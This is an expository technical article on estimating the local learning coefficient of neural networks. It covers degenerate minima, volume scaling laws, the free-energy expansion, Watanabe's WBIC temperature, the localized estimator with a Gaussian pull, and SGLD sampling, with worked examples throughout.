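# Estimating the local learning coefficient of neural networks by sampling

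## Degenerate minima and what the learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes how a neural network's loss behaves around one setting of its weights, usually the setting at which training stopped. Other weights near that point do almost as well. The volume of these weights shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller, and the LLC is the exponent that governs how fast. When the LLC is low, a comparatively large volume of good weights remains even when the allowed increase is very small. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology began to build in the late 1990s with tools from algebraic geometry. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use the LLC as a measure of complexity, as the parameter count is used for simpler statistical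 models.

### Loss, curvature and singular models

A network with d weights corresponds to a point w in d-dimensional space. For an input x it gives each possible output y a probability p(y | x, w). The training loss over n examples,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

is the average negative log-likelihood of the outputs that actually occurred. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole data distribution instead of a sample. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has this form, and so, up to constants, does mean squared error if one assumes Gaussian noise on the outputs. Training can only work with L_n. The LLC is a property of L, which nobody observes directly.

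The standard description of a minimum w* uses the Hessian H, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss. First derivatives vanish at a minimum, so near w* the loss rises by about ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), and the eigenvalues of H give the curvature along d perpendicular directions. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss is shaped like a bowl around w*. If any eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flatter than quadratic in some direction, and the minimum is called degenerate.

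Classical statistics mostly assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl near its minimum. A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to a small change of weights, is positive definite everywhere. Linear regression is the textbook example. A model that breaks either condition is singular. At weights that reproduce the true distribution exactly, the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian of the population loss, so it also describes the curvature of the loss there.

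Neural networks break both conditions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the weights entering it by any positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number doesn't change the function the network computes. A curve of weights therefore gives the same distribution. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, showed that in feedforward ReLU networks for regression, the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector, and the Hessian is degenerate at every weight vector that matches the true distribution exactly.

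This rescaling exists in every ReLU network, whatever the network has learned. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet calls such generic symmetries boring. They are enough to make a network singular, but he sees little reason to care about degeneracy if they are its only source. Degeneracies that occur only at some weights are more informative. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives a simple example in which a column of one weight matrix is zero. The corresponding hidden unit then has no effect on the output, so the weights feeding that unit can take any values. They lose this freedom if the network uses the unit. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore be at minima with quite different degeneracy, and the difference may reflect what each has learned.

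### How the volume of good weights shrinks

Take a minimum w* of the population loss and a closed ball around it in which no weights have a lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose excess loss L(w) − L(w*) is below ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by the behaviour of this volume as ε goes to zero:

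V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ = λ(w*) is the LLC, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Watanabe's theory guarantees this law, with λ rational, if the loss is analytic (a convergent power series represents it near every point) and some technical conditions hold. ReLU networks are only piecewise analytic, a weaker condition. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), the theory typically assumes at least piecewise analyticity. When m = 1, multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ.

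Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two loss functions of two weights, taken from *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 post by Hoogland and van Wingerden. For w₁² + w₂², the excess loss is below ε on a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross instead of a point. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |w₁| < √ε / w₂². If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), the right-hand side exceeds 1 and every w₁ in the square satisfies the condition. Beyond that, the permitted range of w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows. The two regions have a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the cross still has an area of 0.76 out of the square's 4, while the bowl has about 0.0003. Reducing ε by a further factor of sixteen leaves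 the cross with about half of that area and the bowl with one sixteenth.

The result for the bowl generalises to any number of weights. At a regular minimum in d dimensions, the low-loss set is an ellipsoid whose axes have lengths proportional to √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. No minimum can have a higher LLC, because a smooth loss rises at most quadratically close to a minimum. The low-loss set therefore always contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε, and V(ε) cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2). Watanabe's early conference paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* proved the general bounds 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and 1 ≤ m ≤ d for his original version of the coefficient.

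Because λ equals d/2 in the regular case, 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. If the loss depends quadratically on d′ of the weights and not at all on the others, 2λ is exactly d′. In general, 2λ need not be a whole number (for the cross it is one half). Murfet and colleagues concede that this may be disconcerting, but hold that 2λ is the only geometrically sensible count of effective parameters near a point.

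The LLC also has an information-theoretic interpretation. Picking out the low-loss set from the surrounding ball takes −log₂(V(ε)/Vol(ball)) bits, a measure of complexity similar in spirit to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 work on flat minima. This number depends on an arbitrary choice of the tolerance ε, but when m = 1, the LLC λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small ε. Halving it takes one extra bit for the bowl, a quarter of a bit for the cross, and half a bit per weight for a regular minimum.

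The multiplicity m matters less than λ, but it can make λ harder to measure. The simplest loss with m above 1 is w₁²w₂², which Levine uses as an example. Its low-loss area in the same square is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When the excess loss is a product of even powers of the weights, a weight with power 2k has the candidate exponent 1/(2k). λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of weights that share it. Both weights in w₁²w₂² have the candidate 1/2, whereas in w₁²w₂⁴ only the second weight has the smallest candidate, 1/4. The logarithm doesn't change the limiting exponent, but it makes the apparent exponent approach that limit more slowly. Comparing the areas at ε = 0.0001 and at one sixteenth of that value gives an apparent exponent of 0.24 for w₁²w₂⁴, close to the true 0.25, but 0.42 for w₁²w₂², well below the true 0.5.

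### Why the Hessian falls short

The classical measure of basin size is the determinant of the Hessian, the product of its eigenvalues. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the volume for a regular minimum as V(ε) ≈ |det H|^(−1/2) ε^(d/2), up to a factor that depends only on d, so sharper curvature means a smaller basin. All regular minima of a model share the exponent λ = d/2, so only the determinant distinguishes their volumes. For example, w₁² + w₂² and 2w₁² + w₂² both have λ = 1, but their determinants are 4 and 8.

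A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero. The formula then gives an infinite volume, and the logarithm of the determinant, which some earlier work on neural networks used to measure flatness, has no finite value. This is usually the case for neural networks. Curvature also affects volume less than the exponent does at small tolerances. Once ε is small enough, the basin with the lower exponent has more volume, regardless of how wide or narrow the basins are.

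Discarding the zero eigenvalues and counting the rest fixes this only if the loss is constant along the flat directions. It fails when the loss rises along a flat direction more slowly than a quadratic. For example, the single-weight losses w² and w⁴ both have an isolated minimum at zero, so counting free directions gives zero for both. But w² < ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) and w⁴ < ε on one of length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, so counting nonzero eigenvalues gives it no effective dimensions, the same as a constant loss. The tutorial post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gets such a zero count in one of its examples and dismisses it as ridiculous.

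The Hessian does confine the LLC to a range. The post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, from 2024, bounds it from both sides by the rank r of the Hessian, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The lower bound is r/2 and the upper bound r/2 + (d − r)/4. The quarter has a plain origin. Along a flat direction the loss cannot begin with a cubic term, because a cubic is negative on one side and w* would not be a minimum. It therefore rises no faster than a fourth power, and w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. In a large network where most eigenvalues are zero, these bounds leave a great deal open. Even with two weights, losses that share a Hessian can differ in their exponents:

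| Excess loss near (0, 0) | Nonzero Hessian eigenvalues | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ free) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The exponent describes a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, so any measurement at a finite tolerance can give the wrong value. For example, the loss 0.001w² + w⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close to w = 0. But at tolerances well above one millionth, the fourth-power term dominates, and the interval of good weights shrinks as though the coefficient were 1/4.

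### Local and global coefficients

Watanabe's original quantity is the global learning coefficient, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold. It is defined by the same volume law, applied to all weights in the parameter space whose loss is within ε of the lowest attainable value. In Bayesian statistics, it replaces d/2 in the penalty for model complexity. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, state that the global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

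The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ shows why the smallest LLC determines how the total volume scales. It has global minima at −1 and 1. Near −1 it behaves like 16(w + 1)², and the good weights there fill an interval of length about 0.5ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. Near 1 it behaves like 4(w − 1)⁴, and the interval has length about 1.4ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the interval around 1 is about 280 times longer than the one around −1, and the ratio grows without limit as ε falls. The total volume therefore scales as ε^(1/4).

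The global coefficient has two drawbacks for work on trained networks. First, training rarely reaches a global minimum, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives as the reason for a local version. Second, the global coefficient is by definition the same for any two networks with the same architecture and data distribution, wherever their training ended, so it cannot distinguish between them. The LLC can, because it depends only on a neighbourhood of the weights in question. It also does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

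The LLC can vary even along a single connected set of minima. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero everywhere on the two axes. It is roughly w₁²/16 near (0, ½), which gives an LLC of 1/2, and roughly w₂⁴/4 near (½, 0), which gives 1/4. A ball around (0, ½) with a radius above ½ would include part of the horizontal axis, and the exponent would drop to 1/4. Furman and Lau therefore require a sufficiently small neighbourhood. To connect the LLC to Bayesian theory, Lau and colleagues assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good minimum inside the ball.

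The definition also requires w* to be a minimum. At a saddle point, as Levine notes, the loss decreases in some directions. The volume of the set of weights whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does, so there is no exponent to extract.

### From Watanabe's theory to the need for estimates

In regular models, 2λ equals the number of parameters. The first results date from 1999, when Watanabe showed in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* that 2λ is smaller than the number of parameters in non-regular models such as neural networks. Lau and colleagues credit the definition of the global coefficient to Watanabe's 2001 *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, is the primary reference for the theory. Lau and colleagues introduced the local coefficient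 in a 2023 preprint, a version of which was published in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning.

In his early conference paper, Watanabe worked out by hand the coefficient of a small network with two hidden units. The network computes a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), and the true function is zero everywhere. Near the origin, the population loss behaves like (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)². The rule for products of powers does not apply to this sum, so Watanabe changed coordinates, in effect setting a₁ = s, b₁ = t³v − tuv, a₂ = suv and b₂ = t. The loss then becomes s²t⁶v² times a factor that stays positive near the origin.

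The change of coordinates also distorts volumes by a factor |s t³ v|. The rule adjusted for this gives a coordinate with power 2k in the loss and power h in the volume factor the candidate exponent (h + 1)/(2k). This is 1 for s and v, and 4/6 for t, so the coefficient is the smallest of these, 2/3. A regular model with four weights would have a coefficient of 2. So would this model if the true function needed both hidden units, with nonzero weights and distinct slopes, because each minimum would then be an ordinary bowl. The coefficient therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture, and in this example it is lower for the simpler target.

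Such a change of coordinates is called a resolution of singularities. Hironaka proved in 1964 that one always exists, but according to Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, exact values of the learning coefficient come from analyzing specific models, and are available for deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer. *Dead Directions* (2026) considers the computation impracticable for typical neural networks, so one has to estimate the LLC of a trained network.

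## How an average loss becomes an estimate of the coefficient

The volume law defines the LLC but is impractical for measuring it. At a regular minimum with only 100 weights, halving the tolerance divides the low-loss volume by 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, so points scattered at random around the minimum would almost never land in the low-loss set. The standard estimator instead averages the loss over weights sampled from a distribution that strongly favours low loss, then converts the amount by which this average exceeds the loss at w* into an estimate of λ. The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, where λ is a coefficient in the free energy.

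### The free energy

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over the weights, and multiplies it by exp(−nL_n(w)), the probability that the weights w give to the observed outputs. After normalisation, this product is the posterior distribution. Lau and colleagues integrate the product over a small ball B around w*,

Z_n = ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and define the local free energy as F_n = −log Z_n. It is low when much of the prior mass in the ball lies on weights that fit the data well. The same integral over the whole parameter space is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models.

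For large n, the local free energy has the expansion

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder whose size does not grow with n. Lau and colleagues obtain this by adapting Watanabe's proof for the whole parameter space. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) gives the global version with a remainder of order log log n after the λ log n term.

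The λ log n term comes from the volume law. The factor exp(−n × excess loss) is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and negligible where it is far above. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n), the volume of weights with excess loss below 1/n. Taking −log of V(1/n) gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. At a regular minimum λ = d/2, so λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Schwarz introduced in 1978.

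The expansion also shows that greater degeneracy can offset a worse fit. With 10,000 examples, an LLC lower by 10 reduces F_n by about 92, which offsets a training loss 0.0092 higher per example. A region with a slightly worse fit can therefore hold more of the posterior. With a million examples, the same difference in LLC offsets only 0.00014 per example.

Rearranging the expansion gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator, (F_n − nL_n(w*))/log n. F_n is hard to compute because it is the logarithm of an integral with one dimension per network weight. For a network with d weights, a grid with ten points per weight would need 10^d evaluations of the loss. Monte Carlo samplers can draw from a high-dimensional posterior, but they don't compute its normalising constant, which is needed for F_n. Confining the sampler to a ball adds another difficulty.

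Even an exact F_n would give only a rough value of λ. At a regular minimum, the remainder includes half the logarithm of the Hessian determinant, which is a sum over all d directions and can therefore be comparable to λ log n. Dividing by log n reduces this term only slowly as n grows, since log n is only 13.8 for a million examples.

### Why the average is λ

Estimating an average loss from samples does not require the normalising constant. Suppose for now that a sampler could use the population loss L(w) and drew weights w from the ball with density proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). Here β > 0 is the inverse temperature, and a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum.

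Let ε be the excess loss at a sampled point. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the volume with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is cλε^(λ−1) dε. The sampler visits that volume with a density proportional to exp(−nβε), so the excess loss has density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). For the rescaled quantity t = nβε, this is t^(λ−1) exp(−t), the Gamma distribution with shape λ. Its mean is Γ(λ + 1)/Γ(λ) = λ, and therefore

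λ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

The constant c, which contains the curvature of the basin, has dropped out. The average loss therefore depends on the exponent but not on the curvature, whereas the free energy depends on both.

The one-weight losses w² and w⁴ provide a check. This and the small worked examples that follow are direct calculations, not published results. For a loss w^(2k), the derivative of w exp(−nβw^(2k)) is (1 − 2k nβw^(2k)) exp(−nβw^(2k)). It integrates to zero over the whole line, so the average of nβw^(2k) is 1/(2k). That is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, the same values found from the volumes.

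In physics terms, if the loss is an energy and 1/(nβ) is a temperature, the average energy rises by λ for each unit of temperature. Furman and Lau therefore describe λ as the specific heat of the system at low temperature.

A multiplicity above 1 causes an error in the estimate at any finite nβ. For w₁²w₂² on the square with both weights between −1 and 1, the true λ is 1/2, but the logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate by about 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96). This formula gives estimates of 0.42 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.31 at nβ = 30. Exact sampling would not remove the error, because the average loss under the exact distribution is already lower.

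### Noise in the training loss

In practice, a sampler can use only the training loss L_n, and its difference from the population loss matters most near the minimum. For example, suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and a single weight w as its mean. The excess population loss is w²/2, so w* = 0 and λ = 1/2. The excess training loss is w²/2 − wx̄, where x̄ is the average of the n data points, so its minimum is at x̄ instead of 0.

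Sampling with weight exp(−nβL_n(w)) gives a normal distribution with mean x̄ and variance 1/(nβ). The rescaled average excess loss is then

nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(0)) = 1/2 − (β/2) n x̄².

Over repeated datasets, n x̄² averages 1. So at β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the formula averages 0 instead of 1/2, however large n is. At β = 1/log n with a million examples, it averages 0.46.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) shows that the same thing happens at degenerate minima. After a resolution of singularities, the excess training loss times nβ takes the form t − √(βt) ξ, where t has the Gamma distribution above and ξ is a random fluctuation that averages zero over datasets. Because ξ does not shrink as n grows, only a small β suppresses the second term. But nβ must increase with n, or the samples would never approach the minimum and the volume law would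 not apply to them. Setting β = 1/log n satisfies both requirements, though √β shrinks slowly and is still 0.27 at a million examples.

### Watanabe's criterion and its temperature

Watanabe chose this temperature for a different purpose. He wanted an approximation to the free energy that did not require knowing λ, and proposed the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC),

WBIC = E[nL_n(w)], with β = 1/log n,

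where the average is over the whole posterior at that temperature. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2013.

He begins with a free energy F_n(β), in which exp(−nβL_n(w)) replaces exp(−nL_n(w)). F_n(β) is zero at β = 0, where the integral is over the prior alone, and equals the ordinary free energy at β = 1. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of nL_n(w) at that temperature, so the ordinary free energy is the integral of this average from β = 0 to β = 1. Statisticians compute it this way, by sampling at many temperatures, and call the method thermodynamic integration.

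By the mean value theorem, the average loss at some inverse temperature β* between 0 and 1 equals the integral of the average loss over that range. This β* is unique because the average loss strictly decreases as β rises. Watanabe proved that β* log n tends to 1. The expansions make this plausible. The free energy is about nL_n(w*) + λ log n, and the average of nL_n(w) is about nL_n(w*) + λ/β, so the two agree at β = 1/log n. One sampling run at that β can therefore replace runs at many temperatures.

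Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, tested the criterion as an estimate of the evidence on regular and singular models. It generally did adequately with informative priors, but could systematically overestimate the evidence, particularly with small samples. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identifies a term responsible for such an overestimate.

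These results do not carry over directly to λ. The free energy contains constants, such as the prior density at the minimum, that an average at one temperature largely misses. Missing them makes an estimate of the evidence less accurate, but λ does not depend on them. Estimating λ also leaves some freedom in the temperature, because any β = β₀/log n with a fixed positive β₀ gives the right limit. β₀ = 1 is special only because it makes the average loss match the free energy.

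Watanabe also gave a formula for λ that doesn't need the loss at w*. It uses the average of nL_n(w) at two temperatures β₁ and β₂:

λ ≈ (E_β₁[nL_n(w)] − E_β₂[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

In the example with one normal mean, this gives exactly 1/2 because the minimum of the training loss cancels. But it requires a second sampling run, and any error in the two averages affects their difference.

### The local estimator

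WBIC averages over the whole parameter space, so it gives information about the global coefficient. To study one trained network, the samples must stay near its weights. A hard ball would match the theory, but a sampler would then have to respect its boundary. Lau and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian prior centred on w*, which adds a quadratic pull towards that point. The resulting distribution is the tempered local posterior,

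p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where the localization strength γ > 0 sets how strongly the pull acts. Their estimator of the LLC is

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

with β = 1/log n and the expectation taken over this distribution. The pull affects which weights enter the average but does not itself count as loss. In practice, the average runs over samples from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data.

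Furman and Lau, and also Hitchcock and Hoogland, write the pull as γ‖w − w*‖², without the factor of 1/2 in the formula above. But the update rules in both papers correspond to (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², so their values of γ have the same meaning as here.

The theory takes w* to be a minimum of the population loss, but training finds a minimum ŵ of the training loss, or a point close to one. Another adjustment is to use ŵ in place of w* in the formula. This uses the same data twice, and it raises the estimate because L_n(ŵ) is lower than L_n(w*). In the example with one normal mean, replacing 0 with x̄ happens to remove the bias, and the estimate is exactly 1/2 at every temperature.

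Watanabe notes that nL_n(w*) − nL_n(ŵ) averages d/2 in a regular model that contains the true distribution but is much larger in singular models, so he warns against the substitution when evaluating them. The estimator multiplies this difference by β, so its effect goes to zero as n grows, but only at the rate 1/log n. Lau and colleagues saw no adverse effect in their experiments.

### What the theorem guarantees

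Hitchcock and Hoogland state the main guarantee as a theorem adapted from Watanabe. It concerns sampling from a bounded neighbourhood of w*, not sampling with a Gaussian pull. No weights in the neighbourhood may have a lower population loss than w*, and none with an equal loss may have a lower LLC. The temperature is β = β₀/log n. Given further technical conditions, the theorem has two parts:

- The estimate is asymptotically unbiased: its average over datasets tends to the true LLC as n goes to infinity.
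- If the model at w* reproduces the true distribution exactly, the variance of the estimate is at most λβ₀/(2 log n), plus terms that shrink faster.

With β₀ = 1 and a million examples, the leading term of the bound allows a standard deviation of up to 6 for an LLC of 1,000, or 0.6 percent of the coefficient. For an LLC of 1/2, it allows up to 0.13, which is more than a quarter of the coefficient. Halving the variance bound requires squaring the number of examples. The theorem assumes that the expectation over the posterior is exact, so a finite sampling run adds further error.

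A model with mean w² instead of w illustrates the bound at a degenerate minimum. If the data again have mean 0 and variance 1, the excess population loss is w⁴/2 and the true LLC is 1/4. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, estimates from exact sampling average about 0.24, with a standard deviation of about 0.064 across datasets. The leading term of the bound is 0.095. The leading random term remains in this model because w² is never negative. It cancels in the earlier model with mean w because positive and negative values of w contribute opposite fluctuations.

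Most of the technical conditions concern smoothness. The neighbourhood must have a boundary that finitely many analytic inequalities describe, the prior must be suitably smooth, and the log-likelihood ratio between w* and nearby weights must be analytic in w. The prior's support must also be compact, meaning closed and bounded. One further condition, relatively finite variance, restricts the data as well as the model. Let g(x, w) = log p(x | w*) − log p(x | w) be the extra loss on one example when w replaces w*. Relatively finite variance requires that all the best weights in the neighbourhood give the same distribution, and that some constant C > 0 satisfies

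E[g(x, w)] ≥ C E[g(x, w)²]

for every w there. The left side is the excess loss. The mean square on the right controls how much the excess training loss fluctuates between datasets, so the inequality keeps the noise small wherever the excess loss is small.

An example in the plane shows what can go wrong without it. The data come from a standard normal distribution around the origin. The model is a normal distribution with its mean at (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, and its only weight is the angle θ. Every angle is equally wrong, so the population loss is constant, the volume of good weights does not shrink, and the true LLC is 0. But the average of any finite dataset lies slightly off the origin, so the training loss has a minimum at the angle that points towards that average. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, this minimum is typically strong enough to keep the sampled angles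 close to it. The estimate there is about 1/2, entirely because of noise in the data.

The condition holds automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution, as when researchers generate the data from a network of the same architecture. Watanabe states that it also holds for regular models, but generally fails for singular models that cannot reproduce the true distribution. Neural networks trained on natural images or text, which researchers most want to study, may well be such models. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

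### The Gaussian pull and an open conjecture

The theorem does not cover an estimator with a Gaussian pull, even when the data satisfy every condition, because a Gaussian prior is positive everywhere and so its support is not compact. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge this departure from the theory. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss under the pull matches the corresponding free energy in its first two terms, with the same coefficient of log n, which they write λ̃(w*). They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but leave the conditions and the proof to future work. Their evidence for the equality is empirical.

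The estimate can be wrong if γ is too small. The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 at −1 and 1/4 at 1. Suppose we want to estimate the LLC at −1, with γ = 1, nβ = 72,000 and no noise in the training loss. The pull toward −1 reduces the density around 1 by a factor of e², or about 7. But there is so much more good volume around 1 that this region still contains about 87 percent of the probability. Exact sampling would therefore give an estimate of 0.28 instead of 0.5. With γ fixed and n increasing, the estimate would tend to 1/4, the global coefficient. With γ = 10, the probability around 1 is negligible at this n.

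A real sampling run would probably give the right answer even with γ = 1. The loss rises to 1.4 between the two minima, and at nβ = 72,000 this makes the density there lower than at the minima by a factor of about e^100,000. A sampler that starts at −1 would not reach the other minimum in any feasible time, so the estimate would stay local, but only because the sampler fails to sample the stated distribution.

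The Gaussian differs even more from a small ball in high dimensions. With γ = 1, the weight varies with standard deviation 1 along a completely flat direction. With a million such directions, typical exact samples would lie about 1,000 units from w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland see the question of what determines a sampling run's "effective support", the region it actually covers, as central to explaining why local estimates work.

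### The scale of an estimate

At finite settings, γ and nβ also decide which directions count. Consider one direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature h, so that moving a distance u raises it by hu²/2. The tempered local posterior in that direction is a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The contribution to the estimate is therefore

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

Each such direction with positive h adds 1/2 to the true LLC. It adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate when h is far above γ/(nβ), exactly 1/4 when h equals γ/(nβ), and almost nothing when h is far below it. So γ/(nβ) acts as a soft cut-off on curvature.

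Hitchcock and Hoogland used n = 10⁶, β = 1/log n and γ = 1 for deep linear networks. With these settings, nβ is about 72,000 and the cut-off is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Researchers also often set nβ directly. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the cut-off is about 0.03, more than 2,000 times higher. These cut-offs and the values below come from direct arithmetic, not published results.

| Curvature h | Contribution to the true LLC | Contribution to the estimate, nβ ≈ 72,000, γ = 1 | Contribution to the estimate, nβ = 30, γ = 1 |
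|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.115 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.210 | below 0.001 |

The differences add up over many weights. A million directions with curvature 0.001 contribute 500,000 to the true LLC. They contribute about 493,000 to the estimate at the first setting and less than 15,000 at the second.

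Temperature also affects the estimate, even without the pull. The samples have an average excess loss of λ̂/(nβ), so they reflect how the loss behaves at about that height above the minimum. The loss 0.001w² + w⁴ has an LLC of 1/2, but at nβ = 72,000 most samples lie where the w⁴ term is larger, and the estimate is 0.29. At nβ = 30, without the pull, it is 0.25. Reaching 0.49 requires an nβ of about 10⁸, or around two billion examples at β = 1/log n.

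A finite sampling run adds another cut-off, because the sampler needs time to spread along shallow directions. An LLC estimate from a trained network therefore describes the geometry at a scale that depends on the sampling settings, whereas the true LLC describes it in the limit of zero tolerance. Estimates from the same weights and data can differ if they use different values of nβ or γ.

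## Drawing the samples: Langevin dynamics, its variants and their cost

The estimator requires the average training loss over the tempered local posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods approximate this average using a chain of weight vectors. A random rule generates each vector from the previous one, and is chosen so that in the long run the chain visits every region in proportion to its probability. Most LLC estimates use a rule based on Langevin diffusion, because each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

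### From Langevin diffusion to SGLD

Langevin diffusion is a random motion in continuous time. For a distribution with density π(w), it follows

dW_t = ½ ∇log π(W_t) dt + dB_t,

where B_t is Brownian motion. The first term moves the weights towards higher probability, and the second scatters them at random. The two balance when the weights have the distribution π, which the motion then leaves unchanged.

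A computer has to move in discrete steps. The simplest scheme, which Parisi proposed in 1981, holds the gradient fixed for a short time ε:

w_{t+1} = w_t + (ε/2) ∇log π(w_t) + √ε η_t,

where η_t is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. For the tempered local posterior, ∇log π(w) is −nβ∇L_n(w) − γ(w − w*), and computing it takes a pass over all n training examples at every step.

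SGLD, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, replaces ∇L_n with the average gradient g_t over a random minibatch of m examples:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [nβ g_t + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t.

With a million examples and minibatches of 500, each step needs 2,000 times fewer gradients than a step that uses every example. Without the pull and the noise, each step would be one of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate εnβ/2. Welling and Teh lowered ε during a run. Lau and colleagues keep it fixed, as does the implementation described in *devinterp.optim package*, the documentation of a software library from the research organisation Timaeus.

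### The full algorithm

Lau and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode. With the burn-in they recommend, it runs as follows:

1. Compute L_n(w*) on the whole dataset and set w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch and record its average loss at w.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss, add the pull and the noise, and move w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run is long enough.
5. Discard the losses from the first part of the run, called the burn-in.
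6. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by nβ.

Burn-in matters because the chain starts at the bottom of the basin, so its early losses are too low. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of each run for deep linear networks and image classifiers.

Researchers often run several chains from w* with different random numbers and average the results. The spread between chains roughly indicates the sampling error. Lau and colleagues ran four chains of 400 steps on a network with 1.9 million weights that classified handwritten digits, and 20 chains of 200 steps on a small language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain per deep linear network and used the computing time to cover more networks. Chains can agree without having run long enough, since they all start at w* and can all stop while the loss is still rising.

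### Finite steps and finite runs

A quadratic direction shows what the discrete steps cost in accuracy. (The calculations here and in the rest of this section are direct arithmetic unless a source is named.) Let the loss have curvature h in that direction, and write a = nβh + γ. Exact sampling gives the displacement a variance of 1/a. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm multiplies the displacement by 1 − εa/2 at each step and adds noise of variance ε, which leads to a long-run variance of

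1 / (a(1 − εa/4)).

The samples therefore spread too widely and the estimate is too high, by 11 percent when εa = 0.4. The chain diverges when εa is 4 or more. The bias vanishes as ε goes to zero, and *Euler-Maruyama (SGLD)*, a documentation page for the sampling library racecar, still calls the method a good first choice in high dimensions.

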